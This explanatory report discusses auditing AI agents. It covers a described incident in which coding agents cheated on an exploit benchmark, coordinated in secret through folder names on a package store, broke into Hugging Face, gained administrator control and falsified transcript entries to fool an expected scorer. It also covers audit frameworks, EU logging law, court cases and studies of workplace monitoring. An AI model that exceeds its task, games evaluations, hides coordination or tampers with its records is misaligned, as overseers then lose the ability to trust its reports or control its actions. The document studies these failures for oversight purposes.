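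The board was a part of the package store where agents wrote messages in folder names. Agents began their messages with the same two letters, which made them easy to separate from everything else. A long file didn't fit into one name, so agents split it into fragments.

| Content of the board | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| All files and folders in that part of the store | 20 million |
| Entries with the agents' prefix | 1.2 million |
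| Entries that were fragments of files | 1.05 million |
| Files after reassembly | 6,000 |
| Separate messages | 63,000 |

About 82,000 entries did not fit any category. The investigators think these include a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages, which brings the total to over 70,000. Counting raw entries would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about seventeen.

There were about 1,300 transcripts in the end, each covering one agent's run and including its recorded reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

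### Widening the selection

Before the investigators had 1,300 transcripts, OpenAI gave them about 80, then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | The same 285 | The main kinds of message, and that most of the relevant activity was missing |
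| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | The large joint projects, who coordinated them, and the falsified entries |

They discovered the gap on the second visit by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and they could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of these. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then did the same with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of those. Allowing for some that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

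The difference between three and six shows a weakness of the method. A message counts as missing whether its transcript is absent or the searcher overlooked it, so a careless search makes a record look less complete than it is.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's name together with the agents' prefix. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The new rule didn't require anyone to know beforehand what an important transcript looked like, whereas searching for known steps of the break-in was likely to miss agents that had contributed in other ways.

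The wider selection changed the team's account of the incident as well as its figures. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of the agents' aims shifted greatly on the last visit. That visit came after the two days originally planned, and it was when the team first learned about the falsified entries and about an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

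### Tracing messages to writers and readers

Agents wrote in capitals and abbreviations, and a reader could understand few of the messages without knowing what the writer had just been doing. The investigators had an AI model read every transcript in segments. For each segment, the model picked out and summarised the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on. Another program then paired each instance of an agent reading a message with the matching instance of one being written.

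A trace would have stored these links as the work happened. Here the investigators had to infer them from the text, but they could still follow an assignment from the agent that gave it, through others that passed parts of it on, to the agent that carried it out. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with the same coordinator. That coordinator had taken over notes from the agent that set up the board. The earlier agent had the same task but less budget left.

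The database contained about 110,000 apparently separate messages, well above the number on the board. Some were duplicates, and the investigators suspect that more were messages that agents tried to post but couldn't. These extra entries matter little for following a particular assignment, but they make the database a poor basis for counting messages. The investigators also couldn't use the database to detect a missing transcript, because they built it from the transcripts they had.

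### Rebuilding the times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance because it had asked its computer for the date or received a dated reply from a website. They estimated the rest by assuming that every entry between two such moments took equally long:

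$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Here $t_k$ is the estimated time of entry $k$, and $a$ and $b$ are the nearest entries before and after it with known times. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:10 at entry 240. Entry 210 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. If the agent spent eight of those ten minutes waiting for one command, the estimate could be wrong by several minutes.

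To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate.

Wijk and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' estimates were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments. The sample was small, but because the exact times came from OpenAI's systems rather than the transcripts, this check could have exposed a mistake that the larger test shared with the method.

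Timing errors of a few minutes can make it unclear which agent did something first, though they hardly matter for establishing whether hundreds of agents joined the attack on the morning or the afternoon of 11 July. Three agents seem to have falsified an entry before the agent whose method spread to the others did, but the investigators acknowledge that wrong times could also explain this apparent order.

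### How much was missing

On the third visit, the investigators drew a fresh sample of 100 messages from the board and had an AI agent search all 1,300 transcripts for the action that posted each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

They conclude that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of it. The two figures differ because an agent can be in the dataset while part of its run is missing. Some transcripts stopped hours before their agent's last message. Others were missing a stretch because the agent's software environment had reset to an earlier state. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it saw messages of its own that it did not remember sending. A separate estimate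 put the loss from resets at 3% to 4% of activity, which is consistent with the sample.

The calculation used earlier for payments gives a minimum of about 95% for one miss in 100, so "well over" slightly overstates what this sample alone shows. A bigger problem is that the sample came from the same board that OpenAI had used to select the transcripts. An agent that attacked Hugging Face but communicated only by another route would be missing from both the sample and the selected transcripts, so the test would not reveal the omission.

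Besides the main board, agents left messages elsewhere in the package store, on an outside service and in datasets on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages within the store. The investigators' scans suggest that routes outside the store carried only a small share of messages, but those scans mainly covered transcripts of agents that had used the board.

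The investigators used Hugging Face's published timeline for some technical details, but they based their coverage estimate on board messages. A harder test would use a record from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company also analysed with AI agents. Sampling that log instead of the board would measure coverage of the attack itself.

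Agents could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after they gained administrator control of the system that hosted the store. The investigators consider significant changes unlikely. They saw agents try to delete messages, but no attempt succeeded in the transcripts they had. They had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not check whether agents changed the board that day.

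### AI agents as investigators

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". The output often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

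Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception did not find any of the falsified entries. A later search aimed at tampering found 96 affected transcripts, but this is a minimum because the search missed at least one that the investigators knew about from other evidence.

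The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested the first might have exaggerated, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

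GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. They checked the most important claims by hand where they could. Their broad account seems much more reliable than any single anecdote or exact count of a behaviour, because the board, the transcripts and the two companies' own findings all support it.

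### OpenAI's control of the evidence

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model, and the investigators couldn't run it either, so they couldn't repeat a run with one thing changed. For example, they could read that an agent had joined the attack to learn about the scoring, but couldn't check whether it would have joined without that reason.

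OpenAI also defined the investigation's seven questions, which covered matters such as the agents' reasoning, cooperation and concealment between 26 June and 13 July. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, and withheld some methodological details. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

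Critics objected that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI chose the period to investigate, supplied the data, edited the text and could decline to invite the same investigators next time. Some thought the investigators should have refused to proceed without records of how the agents began to cooperate. Others objected to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack.

The investigators concede much of this but stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, but they write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They say that the origins of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope, and that they could not have analysed this much data in the time available without AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*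 reports METR's view that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail.

The critics are right about the terms, but the investigators did have one way to check what OpenAI gave them. They sampled the board and showed that the first transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI confirmed this and supplied more transcripts, and the investigators could repeat the measurement to check whether the second selection was better. They had no such check on anything outside the agreed week.

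### Agents that expected a reader

The two reports give somewhat different reasons for the attack. OpenAI's report stresses that agents thought Hugging Face might hold material and solutions for their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents already had a way to get the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. Many did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing the test and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the answers would have passed. Agents that had already seen their answer described themselves as "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

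Expecting a reader therefore seems to have changed what the agents did, but they kept cheating and looked for ways to make it appear legitimate. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. The falsified entries that the investigators found were obvious tests. The investigators saw no case of an agent successfully changing earlier entries, though more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

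Agents hardly ever wrote about hiding anything from people. They also reasoned candidly, even though their reasoning was in the transcript they expected the scorer to read. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators don't know why agents tried to disguise their actions but not their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to treat it as affecting their score. This evidence suggests that the agents adapted to what they expected the scorer to check, not to being recorded in general.

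It is much less clear how far this applies to other agents. Nobody ran the same agents without the belief in a scorer, so the size of that belief's effect is unknown. The 1,200 agents also picked up ideas from each other, so they cannot be treated as separate cases. Conditions were unusual too. The main model was built for persistence, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and the test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into by the permitted route. The incident also does not show what agents do when they expect a person to read the record. They might behave better or hide their actions more carefully.

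An insurer has no reason to assume that its claims agents are falsifying their records. But it could create a similar incentive to falsify them by training or selecting agents by how good their transcripts look. Agents would gain less from a tidy transcript if the insurer judged them by whether they paid the right amounts.

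## Establishing who is responsible

In claim 7731, "responsible" can refer to the step that caused the overpayment, whoever authorised the payment, or whoever must answer for the loss. These are easy to confuse, for example if the insurer rents its document reader from a supplier.

| Finding | Answer for the claim | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The supplier's document reader misread the invoice | The trace, and re-runs on the same scan |
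| Authority | The handler approved 4,200 euros, within her limit | The approval entry and the rules in force that day |
| Liability | Probably the insurer, perhaps with a claim against the supplier | Contracts, employment law and the facts in the record |

The handler could approve payments of up to 5,000 euros, so she had the authority to release this one even though the amount was wrong. That doesn't mean she caused the misreading or has to repay 3,780 euros. The supplier may not owe the money either, because its contract may exclude liability for misreadings. If it does, the insurer bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the claimant.

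A good record can show who authorised the payment. Finding the cause usually requires re-runs as well, for the reasons given under failure attribution. The record supplies only the facts for deciding liability, and their effect depends on the law. German labour courts, for example, normally don't make employees pay for slight negligence, and they divide the loss between employer and employee when the negligence is ordinary. A court applying that rule would need to know what the handler saw and what her employer expected of her.

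### What to record about the approval

The entry "available on screen, not opened" is accurate, but on its own it makes the handler look careless. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for the failure of an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. This could easily happen here because the handler is the only employee named in the trace. It leaves out the designer who put the invoice behind a link and the manager who decided how many approvals a handler should get through in an hour.

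To judge her fairly, the insurer needs to record more about the circumstances.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The text and figures on her screen | She could only judge what she could see |
| Warnings the software produced but did not display | Somebody else decided to leave them out |
| The options she had, such as rejecting the payment or changing the amount | Approval means less if there was no practical way to refuse |
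| How many approvals were waiting | She may not have had time to open every invoice |
| The rule on opening invoices, and when she was told about it | Breaking a rule she had never seen is a weak ground for blame |
| Her own explanation, added later as a linked entry | The software can't record why she thought the figure was right |

Most of this describes the insurer's decisions, not the handler's habits. The list omits her question about gradual damage because it didn't affect the amount. The size of her queue does reveal something about her work, but a count is enough, without details of the other cases.

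### The five properties in *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues, whose paper appeared in April 2026, ask what an auditor needs before giving a verdict that will stand up to challenge. They write the verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is "comply" or "violate", $r$ is the responsible component or chain, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the system.

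| Property | Auditor's question | Example from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The amount, account and reference number of the transfer |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The pause for approval, and any earlier attempt |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it followed the rules? | Her limit, and whether the invoice was open |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The links from the handler to the claims agent and the payments agent |
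| Evidence integrity | Can I trust the record? | Hashes, signatures and outside time stamps |

Lifecycle coverage is probably the least familiar of these. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a rule blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the record contains only the second attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the rule. Likewise, if a plausibility check had stopped the 4,200 euros before the claims agent asked the handler to approve it, a record without that first attempt would not show that the insurer's own software had already flagged the amount.

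The phrase "responsible component or chain" combines findings that are separate in the claims case. A complete chain would connect the handler, the three agents and the supplier, but it would not show which of them should bear the loss. Nian and colleagues say accountability becomes possible once all five properties hold, which seems right as long as this isn't taken to mean that accountability follows automatically.

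The paper supports its argument with three sets of measurements. In the first, a program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the AI model. These findings are only indirect evidence about audit records, since an agent can have insecure tools and still log every call to them.

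A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the rules and writes a signed record. In tests, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly stopped about six of 500 harmless calls. Aegis is weakest at tracing the chain of delegation behind a call, which matters most for establishing who is responsible. Its records identify the component that made the call but only part of that chain.

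The researchers also tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's text, which an auditor with the right key can use to identify the agent that wrote it. In controlled tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, the score for naming the agent was 21% to 25%, which is far too low to hold anyone responsible. The pattern also can't show whether anybody approved an action.

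The researchers acknowledge that all three tools are their own, and they have not yet audited one working system from beginning to end. The paper is better at specifying what a record needs than at showing how often real records lack it.

It also argues that observability, meaning the traces and dashboards engineers already use, is not enough. A dashboard can show every prompt and tool name and still omit who approved an action, on whose behalf the agent acted, and whether anyone has altered the data. This argument is convincing because the debugging log of the handler's approval had these same gaps.

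Others argue that blocking harmful actions matters more than recording them. Nian and colleagues respond that people still need an explanation for a blocked action, a trace of an allowed one and the origin of any human override. They add that the program that blocks actions can also record them. These points are true, but the objection has some force. A rule that stopped any payment above 1,000 euros until the handler had opened the invoice might well have prevented the loss, which no record could have done. The insurer should build that block before it refines its audit trail, and then record every override.

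### Who should build and keep the record

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The companion report divides the work of identifying agents and recording their actions among the organisations involved.

| Who | Identity | Audit trail |
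|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document where the model comes from and announce important changes | No separate duty |
| Agent developer | Give agents proof of who authorised them and for what | Log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and let users inspect what the agent did for them |
| Deployer (the organisation using the agent) | Set identity rules and renew credentials when an agent or model changes | Adapt logging to the use, protect the logs and set up alerts |
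| Cloud platform | Tie credentials to one environment so that stolen ones don't work elsewhere | No separate duty |
| Whoever runs the orchestration layer | No separate duty | Keep the trail coherent across agents and organisations |

The orchestration layer is the software that coordinates several agents. In the claims case, the insurer runs it, so the insurer can't simply blame the supplier if the document reader's steps are missing.

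The companion report also recommends that organisations decide in advance what happens to an authorisation when an agent keeps working after the person who gave it has logged off. If the payments agent retried a failed transfer the next morning, the insurer would need to know whether the handler's click still authorised the transfer. The report does not say how to settle this, and it has no legal force.

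### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it.

The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

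- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs for any other kind of system to record who checked the output. Bengio and colleagues write that regulators are converging on audit trails that reveal tampering, but Article 12 doesn't mention tampering. A company could therefore comply with its wording and still have a log that would be of little use in a dispute about an approval.

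Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. This duty is in Article 19 of the EU AI Act for providers (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) and Article 26 for deployers. Data-protection law can change the period, and the limits on keeping workers' data are discussed with who may read the record. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs with the documents that law requires.

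Six months is a short time to keep records needed to establish responsibility, because people often bring legal claims years after the event. If the six-month minimum applied to the handler's approval of 12 May 2026, the insurer could delete the entry in mid-November.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation chart doesn't prove that a deployer has done this. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends keeping evidence of who the reviewer is, what they may decide, when they should intervene and whom they can turn to. Such evidence would also protect a reviewer whose employer had given her the job without training her.

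These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
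| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to the design |
| Intended for public authorities, even if already on the market | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

According to the regulation's recitals, the exemption for older systems depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so it can also cover units sold later. A company could buy a listed system in 2029 and have no logging duty if the provider had sold the same unchanged model in November 2027. But agents change often, and replacing the AI model inside one might well count as a significant change, which would end the exemption.

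### Agents outside these duties

The insurer's claims agent is almost certainly outside the AI Act's high-risk category. *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector*, from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, lists the high-risk uses in insurance as risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health cover. The water damage claim involves neither that kind of cover nor pricing. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, places even the handling of health-insurance claims outside the high-risk category.

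The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the uses in Annex III as a complete list. An agent that writes code, books travel or answers customers' questions is outside the list unless its provider intends it for a listed use or builds it into a regulated product. How much the agent can do by itself doesn't determine its classification.

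Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a listed high-risk purpose. It would also treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk if the provider advertises it for almost any use without clearly and consistently excluding high-risk ones. The Commission states that even the final guidelines will not be binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law.

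In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that answers a public official's legal questions about one applicant's entitlement to care benefits is high-risk because the answers influence the decision. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt. The results can look odd, because the AI Act does not require the system at the insurer to be able to log events, but would require it if the handler had worked for a benefits office and asked her question about the wording of a rule there.

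But Annex III also covers AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. The claims agent may not be subject to the logging duties even though a second AI tool that reads its records to rate handlers is. The employer would then have to tell the handlers and their representatives before using that tool. If the insurer adapted an ordinary log-search agent to rate handlers, the insurer might also take on a provider's duties.

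### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Some laws now give companies so little time to report an incident that they need to be keeping usable records before it happens. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 New York will require frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. Neither law applies to an insurer that only uses agents. In the EU, a deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

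The attack on Hugging Face gives an idea of what a company can establish in that time. If both deadlines had applied and had started with the alert of 19 July, the 72 hours would have ended on 22 July and the 15 days on 3 August. On 3 August the outside investigators still lacked most of the transcripts they needed. OpenAI could have reported by either date that its agents had broken into another company, but it took longer to establish with confidence how the agents had worked together. An early report should therefore state which records its authors have examined, and the company should correct it later.

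California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident. A company with poor records may discover it late or never, so the rule works best on companies that already keep good records.

### Chatbot conversations as evidence in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, and the tribunal accepted his screenshot as evidence of the answer. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows the value of having one's own copy of a record. The handler would have no copy if only her employer could open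 the approval entry.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a ChatGPT conversation counted against the New York lawyer who had it. He had relied on court decisions that ChatGPT invented, and he gave the judge screenshots in which he asked whether one of them was real and ChatGPT said it was. The judge still found that he and a colleague had acted in bad faith, and fined them and their firm $5,000. ChatGPT had produced the false cases, but the lawyers were responsible for them because they had a professional duty to check what they filed. Unlike the lawyer, the handler didn't choose her tool, but her duty to check depends on rules that her employer wrote.

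Other rulings concern who may see a conversation. In November 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The order did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright, and the users who wrote the messages were not parties to the case. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence. If a worker uses a chatbot to prepare her answer to a complaint, the conversation may not stay private.

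Whoever presents such a record must also show that it is genuine. US federal courts accept a certificate from a qualified person, who can compare the hash of the copy with the hash of the original. The other side can still argue that the original was incomplete or false.

None of these four cases depended on the step-by-step record of an agent that had acted on its own, but a pending case might. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state filed suit on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet decided whether that is true. Since the dispute is about what OpenAI could have foreseen, the company's records of how staff handled the alert of 27 June may matter more than the agents' transcripts.

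## How recording affects performance and stress

Suppose the insurer tells its handlers that the record will now show whether they opened the invoice before approving a payment. It hopes this will reduce overpayments like the one on claim 7731. Handlers will probably open more invoices, but they may not catch more errors, and other parts of their work may get worse.

### Why the effect is hard to predict

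Economists usually expect monitoring to improve performance. An employee knows more than her employer about how hard she is working, and she may prefer to do less. A record reduces that advantage, so cutting corners is riskier. It can also give her feedback. A handler who learns that she keeps missing wrong amounts on scanned invoices can check those amounts more carefully.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) describes two theories that predict the opposite. Monitoring can signal mistrust, and people who feel mistrusted may put in less effort. It can also cause stress, which may make people work harder for a while and then wear them down, especially if they have little control over how they do the job.

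The effect of recording may also depend on how difficult the task is. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) cites psychological research in which the presence of other people strengthened practised responses at the expense of riskier, experimental ones. An experienced claims handler might therefore settle simple claims faster when someone is watching, but fall back on her usual routine when an unusual policy needs more thought.

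### The average effect

In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined results from 94 samples with 23,461 people in total. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress whatever form it takes.

Siegel and colleagues combined 233 results from 70 samples. They had predicted that monitoring would improve performance, but it didn't. Their results are correlations, written $r$, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The last column below translates each correlation into a comparison between two randomly picked workers, one monitored and one not. If monitoring had no effect, either worker would be equally likely to have the higher score, a 50 to 50 split.

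| Outcome | Samples | $r$ (95% interval) | In 100 random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | No clear difference |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | The monitored worker is more stressed in 56 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | The monitored worker is less satisfied in 56 |
| Rule-breaking and similar conduct | 11 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | The monitored worker does more of it in 55 |

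The translation uses the formula

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. It assumes two groups of equal size with bell-shaped scores, so the numbers are only a guide. Effects this small would be hard to notice in any one handler, but could matter to an employer with thousands of them.

The two meta-analyses agree about performance and stress, but they probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Siegel and colleagues found a small average drop in satisfaction. Ravid, White and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper titled *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), stress that attitudes were better where monitoring was more open and less invasive.

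Employers often monitor people to prevent rule-breaking, yet monitoring and rule-breaking are positively correlated. This result comes from only 11 samples, nearly all from real workplaces that had not assigned monitoring at random. A company that already has trouble with rule-breaking is more likely to install monitoring, which would produce the same correlation. The result is a reason to doubt that monitoring prevents misconduct, but much weaker evidence that monitoring causes it.

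### What the average hides

An average of zero can mean that nothing changes in most workplaces, or that gains in some offset losses in others. Siegel and colleagues estimate how much the true correlation varies between studies, and find a standard deviation of 0.10 for performance and 0.18 for stress. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −0.21 and 0.19 for performance, and between −0.24 and 0.46 for stress. In some settings, then, monitoring is associated with better work or even with less stress.

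In studies where the monitoring system gave feedback, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27, against −0.02 where it didn't. Satisfaction was also lower with feedback, and performance was hardly better, even though feedback ought to be one of the main benefits of monitoring. Perhaps frequent feedback reminds people that they are being monitored. Jobs with automatic feedback, such as call-centre work, may also be more stressful for other reasons.

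Laboratory studies found no relationship between monitoring and stress, while studies in real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16. At that correlation, if each monitored worker were paired with an unmonitored one, the monitored worker would be the more stressed of the two in about 59 pairs out of 100. In one of the laboratory studies, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is hardly long enough for resentment to develop, and they had no job to lose.

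Half of the studies in this meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier. *AI-Driven Performance Monitoring and Employee Psychological Well-being* (Dixit, Godse and Patre, 2026) covers research up to 2026, but it can't replace the older figures because it is a bibliometric analysis, which maps what researchers have published without combining the effects they measured.

Liu and colleagues propose a newer explanation for the zero average: monitoring makes people feel treated as objects, and they react to this feeling in opposite ways. Some become hostile, are ruder to colleagues and work less well, while others treat the monitoring as a problem to solve and work better. The evidence comes from an online experiment with 240 people, a survey of 224, and a ten-day study in which 96 people gave 612 daily reports. Employees who had negotiated personal arrangements for training and development were more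 likely to react constructively. But it is hard to tell from the survey and daily reports whether the feeling or the behaviour came first, and employers may offer such arrangements mainly to people who already do well.

### Checking as a deterrent

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who gets which treatment. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues tested whether monitoring deters cheating. Call-centre workers who asked the public for donations earned more for each pledge they reported, so they had a reason to invent some. The company checked by phoning a sample of the supposed donors. The researchers varied how much of this checking the workers could notice, while the company checked more calls than it revealed, so the researchers could count false pledges even where workers thought there was little checking.

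When checking appeared to fall, a significant share of the workers reported more false pledges, but many others didn't change their behaviour. Those who reported more tended to be workers who thought the company treated its staff badly. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that workers respond strategically to monitoring, though only some of these workers did.

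Deterrence works on people who know they are doing something wrong. It might stop a handler from approving payments without looking at them, but it would do little to keep a careful handler from misreading the amount on a blurred invoice.

Checking one thing can also make people neglect another. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of that work. Quality improved only when mistakes carried harsh penalties. Punctuality, which nobody monitored, got substantially worse whatever the penalty. About 10% of the students stole coins, and monitoring did not affect the rate of theft.

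Employees report something similar about ordinary jobs. *The case against performance metrics* (McNamara, 2026) describes a University of Queensland survey of 283 employees in 23 British industries, in which people under intense monitoring gave less priority to tasks that nobody tracked. A survey is weaker evidence than the coin experiment, but the findings agree. At the insurer, the neglected tasks might include phoning an upset claimant or helping a new colleague.

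### Hiding better methods

The workers Bernstein studied at a mobile-phone factory in southern China were hiding good work. The factory had 14,000 employees, and managers could see across its floors, which were several football fields long. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the production lines without telling their co-workers that they were researchers.

For many tasks, operators soon taught the students both the official method, which they used when a manager was in sight, and a faster one. For instance, workers were supposed to attach bar-code labels one at a time with both hands. One student said the unofficial method was at least four times as fast. Operators hid such methods from managers because explaining them took time and might get the operators into trouble. Production therefore slowed down when managers came near, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty.

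Bernstein then ran an experiment based on an operator's suggestion. For five months, two randomly chosen production lines worked behind curtains like those around a hospital bed. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so the experiment compared four groups behind curtains with 28 in the open.

| Average output, defect-free devices per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines behind a curtain | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
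| Open lines | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The two changes differ by 24.9 devices an hour, or about 12%. When Bernstein allowed for lasting differences between individual lines, the estimate fell to between 15 and 17 devices, or 7% to 8%. The operators received a flat rate per shift, so they earned nothing extra for the increase.

The Hawthorne effect is when people work harder just because researchers are paying attention to them. It probably doesn't explain this result, because the night shift thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, and the night shift's output rose even more. A bigger weakness is that only two physical lines had curtains, so one unusual crew or machine could have affected the result a lot.

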